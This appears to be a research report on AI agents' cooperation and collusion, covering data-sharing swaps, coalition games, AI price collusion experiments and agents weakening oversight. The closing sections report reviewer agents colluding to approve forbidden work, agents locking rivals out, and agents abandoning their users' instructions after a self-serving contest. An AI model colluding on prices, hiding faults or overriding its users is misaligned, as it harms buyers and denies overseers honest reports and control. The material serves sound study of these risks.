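Data, software and trained models differ from the sellers' product because an owner can give away a copy and keep the original. Two agents who swap such goods lose nothing directly, but the swap can hurt their competitors. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, 2026) shows how a series of swaps can leave every agent worse off.

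In the model, an agent's payoff is the number of goods it holds minus β times the number each rival holds, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the two agents compete. In a swap, each partner gains a good worth 1 but loses β because the other gains one too, so each is better off by 1 − β. If β is the same for every pair, each agent outside the swap loses 2β, because two of its rivals now have one more good.

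Suppose agents X, Y and Z each hold a different dataset, and β is 0.9 for every pair. Each starts with a payoff of 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. Only changes in payoff matter, so the negative sign has no special meaning.

| After this step | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| X and Y swap | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| X and Z swap | −0.6 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Y and Z swap | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

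In every swap, the two partners gain 0.1 each and the third agent loses 1.8. By the end, each agent has gained 0.1 twice and lost 1.8 once.

Yang and Kandasamy call an allocation stable if no two agents can gain by another swap. The only stable allocation in this example is the last one, in which everyone holds everything. All three agents prefer the start, so no allocation here is both stable and Pareto efficient among the agents. The start is Pareto efficient because any sharing that helps one agent hurts another, but it is unstable because any two agents would gain by swapping.

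They prove a more general result for agents whose β values with all their rivals add up to at least 1. If no agent starts with every good, sharing cannot make any of them better off without making another worse off. To see why, take the agent that receives the fewest new goods, and suppose first that every other agent receives the same number. Its gain from its own new goods is then no larger than its loss from its rivals' new goods. Any extra goods its rivals receive can only make it worse off.

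If every pair competes equally, three agents reach this threshold at a β of 0.5 and eleven agents reach it at 0.1. A large group can therefore harm itself by swapping even if no two members compete strongly. Below the threshold, sharing can help everyone. If β is 0.3 in the example with X, Y and Z, each agent's payoff rises from 0.4 at the start to 1.2 at the end.

The bad outcome depends on agents looking only one swap ahead. After X and Y have swapped, X can gain 0.1 by swapping with Z, but Y and Z then have reason to swap as well, which leaves X at −2.4. If X foresees this and trusts Y to refuse Z too, it does better by stopping at −0.7. As in the sellers' market, the outcome depends on what each agent expects of the others. A mistake is harder to correct here, though, because an agent cannot take back a dataset that its rival has copied.

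#### Which starting point to compare with

Yang and Kandasamy also design a procedure in which a planner, such as the administrator of a data-sharing group, proposes swaps to the members. Accepting every proposal is an equilibrium, no useful swap remains at the end, and no member would have done better by staying out while the others took part. In the example with X, Y and Z, the procedure still lowers everyone from −0.8 to −2.4.

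These facts are compatible because the promise to members compares joining with staying out while the others swap. A stricter promise, that nobody ends up worse off than at the start, would let an agent with nothing to offer block every swap between its rivals. Yang and Kandasamy reject the stricter promise for that reason, and because the rivals could swap privately anyway. Their argument is sound if private swaps are easy. If agents would rarely find or trust each other without the planner, the planner causes much of the harm, and the analyst should compare the outcome with agents' positions at the start. For example, a data-sharing platform could truthfully say that every member gains by joining, even if the platform leaves all of them worse off than they were at the start.

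The planner also cannot rely on agents to report what they hold. Yang and Kandasamy prove that an agent can sometimes gain by hiding a good. The planner may then arrange for the agent to receive that good again, in a swap that a rival would otherwise have made.

The core is a poor guide in this setting. If four agents each start with one good and β is 0.9, full sharing gives each a payoff of −6.8. If three of them leave and swap only among themselves, they get −3.3 each. They do better only because there is less sharing, and each could then gain another 0.1 by swapping with the fourth. A group that wants to leave may therefore break up as soon as it has left.

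The model treats every good as equally valuable and includes only the competing agents, and both simplifications matter when an analyst applies it. Yang and Kandasamy mention drug companies, which could develop medicines faster if they shared research data. Companies with the same data may also have to compete harder on price, so their customers could gain part of what the companies lose. A pact not to swap would raise the payoffs of X, Y and Z, but the public might lose more than the three gain, as it does with the sellers' cartel.

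### Agreements that help outsiders

Some agreements benefit people who did not sign them. If several companies' agents agree to check widely used software for security flaws, everyone who uses it is safer. Agents may make too few such agreements, because each would prefer the others to do the work.

Ray analyses this with a model of pollution control that also fits security checks. Each unit of work is worth 1 to every agent, and an agent that does z units bears a cost of z²/2. An agent on its own does 1 unit, since the next would cost it more than the 1 it gains. The members of a coalition of size s take each other's benefits into account, so each does s units. With four agents, the payoffs are:

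| | Each member | Each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 3.5 | 14 |
| Three agree | 5.5 | 9.5 | 26 |
| All four agree | 8 | – | 32 |

An agent that leaves the full agreement gets 9.5 instead of 8 if the other three continue, and they do, because none of them gains by leaving too. The leaver benefits because the others keep working together, unlike in the sellers' market, where they split after a departure and the leaver ends up worse off. The agents can therefore fail to reach the best arrangement even though they know all the payoffs and can sign binding contracts.

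Counting only the members' surplus leads to the opposite mistake in this case. Compared with no agreement, the agreement among three agents raises its members' total payoff by 6 and the outsider's payoff by 6. If the agreement cost 8 to set up, an analyst who counted only the members' gain might reject it, although it would bring a net gain of 4 overall.

Adding agents does not always make cooperation harder. With five agents, the full agreement gives each a payoff of 12.5. If one left, another would leave too, and the first would get only 10.5, so it stays. Full agreement fails with six or seven agents but holds again with eight, thirteen and twenty. These numbers depend on the cost formula and on departures being final, but they show that an agent's decision to free ride depends on whether its departure would lead others to leave.

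Ray's model also limits how bad the outcome can get. The largest coalition always contains more than half of the agents, and a hundred agents form at most seven coalitions. If cooperation broke down further, the agents would lose so much value that one of them could profit by proposing a larger agreement.

Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, gives an example in which agents can pay each other to join. Players 1 and 2 can earn 12 together, 1 and 3 can earn 13, 2 and 3 can earn 14, and all three can earn 24. A player alone earns nothing, unless the other two form a coalition, in which case it gets 9 from what they produce. Suppose player 1 arrives first, then player 2, then player 3:

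1. If player 2 refuses to join player 1, the two compete to sign up player 3. Player 1 would bid at most 13 − 9 = 4, because it gets 9 if it loses. Player 2 would bid up to 14 − 9 = 5. Player 2 wins by paying 4 and keeps 10.
2. Player 1 therefore has to offer player 2 at least 10 to join.
3. Player 3 can get 9 by staying out once the other two have joined, so it has to receive at least 9.
4. That leaves player 1 with 24 − 19 = 5, so it prefers to stay out and collect 9.

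Players 2 and 3 form a coalition, and the total is 23 instead of 24. Maskin finds a similar result for every other order of arrival. He objects that cooperative theory usually assumes that everyone joins one coalition, even in versions that use partition functions. The loss of 1 in his example is small, but an analyst who used a rule such as the Shapley value would miss it, because the rule assumes that there are 24 to divide.

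Faster bargaining may not remove such losses. In Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, agents can renegotiate their contracts over time. They reach full agreement without delay when it is efficient. When full agreement is inefficient and agreements benefit outsiders, they delay, and the loss can persist even as bargaining frictions disappear. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) finds that agents can agree at once and still form inefficient coalitions, even if any set of coalitions would profit from merging. AI agents that exchange offers within seconds could therefore quickly settle on an agreement that excludes someone whose participation would help them all.

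### Agents that could not agree to hold back

Anthropic asked agents with no such agreement to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that sent the system job requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A simple model shows why no agent would slow down alone. In it, ten agents share a system that can do 100 units of work a second. Answering a request takes 0.2 units and running a job takes 10. The system picks at random which requests to accept.

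| Requests per agent per second | Jobs run per second | Jobs for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten send 1 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| All ten send 30 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Nine send 1, one sends 30 | 9.2 | 0.24 for each of the nine, 7.1 for the other |

If every agent held back, each would get more than twice as many jobs as when they all flood the system. But an agent that floods it while the others hold back gets about seven times as many jobs as it would by holding back too. An agreement among only nine of the ten agents leaves its members with 0.24 jobs each, fewer than with no agreement. As with the two sellers that joined, the outsider's response takes away the members' expected gain.

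Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had held back, so we can't tell from its figures how much they lost. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for using a shared system, but does not report testing one with the job queues. It says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives, and on how readily the underlying model cooperates.

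A forum could also help agents harm outsiders. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel used it to agree on minimum prices. Like an agreement to limit requests, this sellers' cartel requires its members to hold back and raises the payoffs of those who do. But the cartel withholds goods that buyers want, while the limit leaves capacity for other people who need it. An operator that reads only the agents' messages about "avoiding a wasteful race" could easily confuse the two, so it should also check how prices, output and waiting times change for people outside the agreement.

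## Measure the harm from price agreements among AI sellers

Researchers have measured harm to outsiders most thoroughly in markets where AI agents set prices. In these markets, the buyers' loss depends on how far prices rise above the competitive level.

### The collusion index

Most of these studies compare the sellers' profit with what they would earn by competing and what they would earn by acting as one:

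collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In the sellers' market, each seller earns 9 under competition and 12 under a full cartel. If each supplies 2.5 units, the price is 14.5, each earns 11.25, and the index is (11.25 − 9)/(12 − 9) = 0.75.

| Total quantity | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 13 | 14.5 | 16 | 19 |
| Profit of each seller | 9 | 11.25 | 12 | 9 |
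| Collusion index | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Buyers' loss, as a share of their loss under a full cartel | 0% | 55% | 100% | 160% |

The index measures the sellers' gain, which can be a poor guide to the buyers' loss. At an index of 0.75, buyers have lost only 55% of what a full cartel would cost them. If the sellers supply just 3 units in total, the price rises to 19, but the sellers lose so many sales that each earns 9 again. The index is then zero, as it is under competition, but buyers are worse off than under a full cartel. An analyst should therefore also check the price.

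### Sellers that learned by trial and error

The early evidence came from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table that estimates how much profit each possible price will bring, now and later, in each situation. After every period, it adjusts only the entry it just used. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

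In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two such sellers compete with no knowledge of the market and no way to communicate. Their prices settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. With three or four sellers, the effect was smaller but still substantial.

The study also tested what kept prices high. Economists call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Otherwise, the sellers may just have failed to find a better strategy. Calvano and colleagues looked for such a scheme by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level.

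Critics doubted this could happen in a real market because learning took hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price a day, even 100,000 periods would last 274 years. Speed is less of an obstacle now. Frick (2026) finds in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that newer learning algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which would take five weeks if sellers changed their prices every minute.

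Another objection was the choice of algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning for pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning sellers do not collude if they keep experimenting enough. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices become fixed once experimentation ends.

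### The first language-model sellers

Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

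The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the prompt affected how much more. One prompt told them to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and another reminded them that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first prompt, while the average profit with the second corresponds to a collusion index of 0.55. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents without it also knew that lower prices sell more. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* also found prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and reports that results differed between prompts in English and Portuguese.

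Fish and colleagues then tested whether worry about price wars kept prices up. They went back to an earlier point in a game, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Its price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about as much. These effects are small, so fear of a price war is probably only part of why prices stayed high.

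The owner of an AI seller might not notice any of this. When asked whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, GPT-4 said it would not and called collusion illegal and unethical.

The problem persisted with a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the first prompt, using GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning level. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of 0.43. The median profit gives an index of 0.60, so a minority of runs with low profits pulled the average down.

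### What a private channel adds

In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. In round 1, one of them wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. Dividing up customers this way can harm buyers even if the sellers never agree on a price, because each buyer has fewer sellers to choose from.

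The identical prices of the agents without a channel are weaker evidence of collusion. If all sellers have the same cost and customers always buy from the cheapest, competition also leads to identical prices, at or just above cost. Knowing how far the prices were above the wholesale cost of 10 would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report this. Its result shows how quickly the agents reached an agreement, but it cannot be used to calculate an index or the buyers' loss.

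### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well buy pricing agents built on different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether this protects the firms' customers. Four AI sellers, each told to maximise its long-run profit, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. They used the cheapest model from each of four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

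Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each seller had an incentive to undercut the others. If only one cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, and each rival's would fall to 0.08.

Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and measured the last 50 periods. The table again shows the buyers' loss as a share of what they would lose under a full cartel. A market counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

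| Models | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' loss | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 119% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 111% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 101% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 68% | 14 of 20 |
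| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 31% | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 85% | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 15% | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 9% | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 6% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets show why the index is not enough. They have the highest average price in the table, even though their index is below zero, which would suggest fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. The sellers lost so many customers that they earned little, and buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Four of the all-Gemini markets also got stuck at 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit.

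Results also vary widely between runs, which averages don't show, so an analyst who runs such a test only once could misjudge the harm. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, and most of the rest settled between 1.6 and 2.2. Even with one model of each kind, where buyers lost least on average, 3 of the 20 markets ended near the monopoly outcome.

#### Who led prices and who gained

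Markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because Gemini started with the highest price and still had the highest when it stopped cutting. It opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50 and the other two models' opening prices varied. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed theirs. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73.

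But Gemini's rivals gained more from the higher prices. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. With its lower price, DeepSeek attracted enough customers to reach an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee says the order was the same when all four models competed, but in that market Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 to 0.12.

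Economists have long described markets in which one human seller, the price leader, holds the price up while the followers charge a little less and sell more. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts. The seller whose prompt favoured high prices charged more, and its rival earned more. An investigator who looks only for the seller with the highest profit may therefore miss the one that raised the price.

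The followers kept their advantage because the leader seldom responded. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18%. Prices stayed high despite little retaliation, apparently because the other sellers did not try larger cuts.

#### Does variety protect buyers?

Lee's results do not support a general rule that mixing models lowers prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the four single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest reduction came from having one of each model, which gave an index of 0.02, and the size of that reduction was almost the same in both batches of runs. The other effects of mixing are less certain, and the effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed direction between batches.

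Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some differences between sellers lower prices much more than others. Two agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, charged 22% more than the competitive price when both were instructed to value long-run profit. This markup fell to 10% if one of them focused on immediate profit, to 7% if one had less access to data on its rival's past prices, and to between 2% and 8% if a language model competed with a Q-learning seller. Prices were still 21% above the competitive level when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, which followed the larger model's lead.

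Prices also moved closer to the competitive level as the number of sellers rose, from 36% above it with three patient sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic reports collusion in games with up to eight agents, so five sellers are not enough to prevent collusion for every model and market.

### Evidence from petrol stations

Measuring harm in a real market is harder because nobody can observe what prices would have been under competition. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues dealt with this by comparing local German petrol markets before and after stations adopted pricing software. According to Lee, where two stations competed, margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. The rise was 28% in a 2020 working-paper version of the study. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would cost drivers an extra 2.2 cents a litre.

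This pattern suggests that the software reduced competition. It is hard to explain by better demand forecasts or lower costs, because a single adopter should then have gained too. But the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so some stations may be in the wrong group.

The study also provides only indirect evidence about today's AI agents. The stations adopted their software before language models could set prices, and the data do not show whether the software learned to keep prices high or followed human-written rules. Keppo and colleagues note that pricing by language models is still too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

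Other research shows that software can raise prices without any punishment scheme. Lee cites work by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that all sellers' prices rise when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. A shop that changes its prices once a day gains little by undercutting a rival that can respond within the hour.

### Agreement, signalling or parallel behaviour

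Buyers pay the same high price whatever caused it, but a remedy has to address the cause. Blocking private messages, for example, does not stop sellers from coordinating through public prices.

Sellers have an agreement if they exchange promises about prices, as Anthropic's agents did in their private channel. They are signalling if they communicate through prices alone, for example when one raises its price and waits for the others to follow. Their behaviour is parallel if they charge similar prices without responding to one another, because they have the same costs or run on the same model. Lee's Gemini sellers all charged 3.00 in the first period, before any of them had seen a rival's price, so neither an agreement nor signalling can explain the match.

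Messages are the most direct evidence of an agreement. If there are none, or an investigator cannot read them, changing the market can help identify the cause. The table shows what an analyst would expect under each explanation.

| Change to the market | Agreement | Signalling | Parallel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller has to cut its price | The others punish it, then return to the agreed price | The others follow the price down, and up again when it rises | The others keep their prices |
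| A new rival enters | Prices fall unless the newcomer accepts the terms | Prices recover if the newcomer learns to follow | The newcomer sets its price by its own costs and model |
| One seller changes its model | The price lasts if the new model keeps the promise | The price depends on whether the new model leads or follows | Only that seller's price changes |

#### What a forced price cut can show

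This test is easy to misread, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They then switched off learning and forced one seller in each pair to cut its price for one period. In 1,013 pairs the rival lowered its price, which looks like punishment, and in 1,006 both sellers later returned to their earlier prices, which looks like forgiveness.

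They then forced a seller to raise its price. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by lowering its own, just as it had after a cut. A seller protecting a cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a move towards the monopoly price. In about nine pairs out of ten, the two sellers' fixed rules led back to the same prices from every starting point, so prices returned there regardless of what had disturbed them.

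The response made a simple price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a seller that planned ahead with full knowledge of its rival's rule could have earned 17.5% more on average. High prices lasted because neither seller had discovered such a plan. The 17.5% gain applies to sellers that have stopped learning. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, the average gain was 10.4%.

Newer algorithms may punish more effectively. Frick finds that punishment made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations, and in the rest the possible gain from a cut was typically only hundredths of a percent. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes sellers whose behaviour fits a scheme of rewards and punishments. So the results for Q-learning don't show that AI sellers in general are unable to punish.

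A sound test should include both forced price increases and forced cuts, and both brief and longer deviations. With language models, an analyst can use Fish and colleagues' method of returning to an earlier point in the game, then run the market from there several times with the forced change and several times without it. Comparing the two sets of runs separates the rivals' response from ordinary variation.

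#### What a new rival or a new model can show

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched sellers with partners from other pairs. A price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, although every seller had charged high prices with its original partner. The high prices came from habits that each original pair had developed together, and these did not carry over to a new market.

Calvano and colleagues had tried the same thing but let the sellers keep learning. The profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Replacing a rival may therefore help buyers only temporarily, so the test should run long enough to show whether prices rise again.

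Language models may depend less on familiar partners, because they bring general knowledge about competition to every market. In Lee's experiment, models with no shared history reached high prices within about 30 periods. A new rival built on the same model may therefore change little, so changing the model is the more informative test.

When two GPT sellers replaced two of the four Claude sellers, the index dropped from 0.79 to −0.04. This drop does not by itself show that the change broke up a silent understanding and restored competition, because only 3 of the 20 mixed markets settled, 6 ended near the monopoly outcome, and in 3 the average price fell below cost. Buyers benefit from below-cost prices only for as long as the sellers can afford them.

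### What simulated markets leave out

New entrants, differences in sellers' costs, and penalties for breaking the law could each reduce the harm in real markets, but none does so reliably. People often raise these factors in response to all these experiments.

High profits attract new sellers, but their entry protects buyers only if they stay independent of the cartel. Suppose a fourth seller enters the example market while the cartel's three members continue to supply 2 units each. The newcomer earns the most by supplying 3 units. The price then drops from 16 to 13, the same as before the cartel, and each member earns only 6. But the members could offer the newcomer an equal share of the cartel's profit of 36. Each seller would then earn 9, so the newcomer would lose nothing, each member would gain 3, and buyers would still pay 16.

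Differences in cost or quality make it harder for sellers to settle on a common price, but they did not prevent high prices in the experiments. Calvano and colleagues still found high prices when sellers differed in costs and demand. Fish and colleagues gave one seller a better product, and both sellers still charged more than the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that differences in patience and access to data protect buyers better than differences in cost or quality do.

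Legal risk is the most serious omission, because a simulated seller cannot be fined. Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the behaviour of GPT-5-mini sellers, and the models in Andon Labs' September 2026 vending-machine round formed no cartels even without a penalty. However, a firm may not realise it is at legal risk if its agent only watches and follows public prices.

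Simulations can also understate the danger. Neither Lee nor Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate, but real agents may be able to email each other. The experiments are more useful for comparing models, prompts and market rules than for predicting how much buyers will overpay. Predicting that requires prices from the actual market and a credible estimate of the competitive price, for example from prices in similar markets where only one seller uses an AI agent.

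## Check whether the agreement weakens human oversight

When one AI agent checks another's work, both agents may gain if the report is wrong. The person who relies on the check sees only that report, whereas buyers who overpay can at least see the price. The outsider to the agents' agreement is then their own principal, or whoever oversees them.

### Side agreements with a supervisor

Economists first studied this problem in human organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind his 1986 model, considers a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In its example, the agent is a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample and reports to the principal, who sees only that the pieces have arrived.

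If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two do better by understating the number of faults and sharing the gain. The reports then contain no information, and the principal would be better off without the engineer.

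Suppose a checking agent earns 10 for reporting a fault, and the checked agent loses 30 if the fault is reported. The checker will stay silent for any payment above 10, and the checked agent will pay anything below 30. If they settle on 20, each is 10 better off than with an honest report:

| | Fault reported | Fault hidden for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking agent | +10 | +20 |
| Checked agent | −30 | −20 |
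| Principal's loss from the fault | 0 | 500 |

The principal's loss of 500 does not affect the bargaining. The agents would make the same deal whether the fault cost the principal 5 or 5 million.

### What it costs to remove the temptation

A payment suits both agents only if it is more than the checker's reward and less than the checked agent's loss, so no such payment exists if the reward is at least as large as the loss. The principal can raise the reward to 30, cut the loss to 10, or make hiding a fault riskier.

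Raising the reward costs 20 more per fault, or 1,000 if there are 50 faults in 1,000 checks. A checker that cares only about its average pay would accept 1 less in fixed pay per check, so the principal could recover the full 1,000. Tirole finds a similar exception, in which hidden payments do no harm because the supervisor does not mind risk and can bear all of it. If the reward is only a score that a developer uses in training, raising it costs no money.

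False reports are the harder problem. A checker that earns 30 per fault has reason to report faults in sound work, so the principal should pay only for faults that someone can confirm. The reward should also not exceed the 30 that the other agent loses when a fault is found. If the reward were 35, the two agents could create a real fault on purpose, report it and share a profit of 5.

Cutting the checked agent's loss to 10 makes it less careful. If taking care costs the agent 2 and lowers the chance of a fault by 10 percentage points, the agent takes care when it would lose 30 for a reported fault, because care saves it 3 on average. When it would lose only 10, care saves it 1, which is less than care costs, so it stops taking care. Tirole concludes that the risk of side agreements limits how strong an organisation's incentives can be.

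An independent audit of some approvals avoids both problems. Suppose that when an audit uncovers a hidden fault, the checked agent loses its usual 30 and the pair pays a further 50 in fines. If the principal audits a share q of approvals, the pair's joint gain from hiding a fault is 30(1 − q) − 10 − 50q, or 20 − 80q. The gain disappears when q reaches 25%. With 950 honest approvals, that means about 238 audits. If each audit costs less than about 4.2, this is cheaper than raising the reward without cutting fixed pay. The auditor must also be harder to bribe than the checker.

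The agents may also make their deal before anyone has looked for faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. Suppose checking costs the checker 1 and finds a fault 20% of the time, and neither agent knows yet whether there is one. Checking then earns the checker 1 on average and costs the other agent 6, so both gain if the other agent pays the checker between 1 and 6 not to check. To prevent this deal, the reward has to be 35, above the 30 that would keep a checker honest about faults it has found. With a reward that high, the principal would need some other protection against faults made on purpose.

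AI agents can pay each other without using money. Tirole expected most hidden payments in human organisations to be non-monetary, and cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's finding that foremen in French public bodies usually sided with their workers. Two agents that check each other can trade silence. Suppose each has made a fault, and an agent earns 10 for reporting the other's fault and loses 30 when its own is reported. If neither reports, each is 20 better off than if both had reported, and an investigator would find no transfer of money.

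Tirole adds that long relationships help enforce such deals, for the same reason that repeated dealings sustain a cartel. He sees this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

### Agents that approve each other's work

Moving agents around is less effective if they carry over a habit of approving each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of language-model agents check each other's work over many rounds, with a reward that usually favoured approval. Cahyono reports that pairs came to approve each other's work against their instructions in 94% of trials across ten models, sometimes after an explicit agreement and sometimes without one.

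In his October 2026 follow-up, Cahyono started with 45 pairs of agents that had already begun to do this, 15 from each of three models, and changed one condition at a time. The table shows how often both agents then gave an approval that their instructions forbade.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
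| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never behaved this way, so the reward started the habit, but the agents' memory of past rounds kept it going. The penalty results are a weak test of fines in general, because the penalty was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, which left the agents little reason to choose either way. A larger penalty might have worked better.

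Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of the earlier rounds. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never gave a forbidden approval, but its partner still gave one in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, many newcomers began giving them too. When the newcomer was a different model, the pair returned to approving each other's work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

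The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause, which was that the instructions set a standard of evidence the agents had no way to meet. Once Cahyono made the standard achievable, the agents went back to checking and approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. He considers the original behaviour a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and its persistence the real problem. An overseer who finds agents approving work without checking it should therefore ask whether an honest agent could have followed the rule.

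The study used one kind of task and only pairs that had formed the habit fairly quickly, so it may overstate how long the habit lasts. *PROVE* (2026) argues that limiting agents' memory, as wiping it does, removes what makes them useful in long tasks. It also argues that changing incentives or monitoring for collusion requires control over how the agents are deployed. It instead proposes training agents to withhold approval while evidence is missing and give it once the evidence arrives.

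### Three agents with conflicting instructions

The agents in those pairs had similar interests from the start. Anthropic ran an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite one program in different programming languages. These agents began as opponents, but some of them reached an agreement at their users' expense.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each Claude model it tested. The sabotage began because the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Anthropic classified the outcomes as follows:

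- Force: an agent ended the conflict by locking others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%). Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Runs are categorized only by how they ended, so a run counts as a truce even if one agent had locked out the others before backing down.

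Many of the truces improved oversight. The agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. The human could then learn that the instructions contradicted one another, which no single agent's user knew.

Some Mythos 5 agents decided for themselves which programming language to use by holding a performance contest. In the contest Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust won, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript stopped following their users' instructions.

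#### Was the contest a good agreement?

The agreement bound the agents but not their users. If the TypeScript user noticed the result and repeated the original instruction, that user's agent would have a reason to restart the conflict. The deal may have been stable only while two of the three users did not know about it.

Its fairness is doubtful too. The Rust agent expected to win the contest it proposed, and in its reasoning it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favoured Rust. A random draw would have given the three users equal chances. A performance test could be justified if the users wanted performance, but a user might prefer TypeScript because their colleagues can maintain it.

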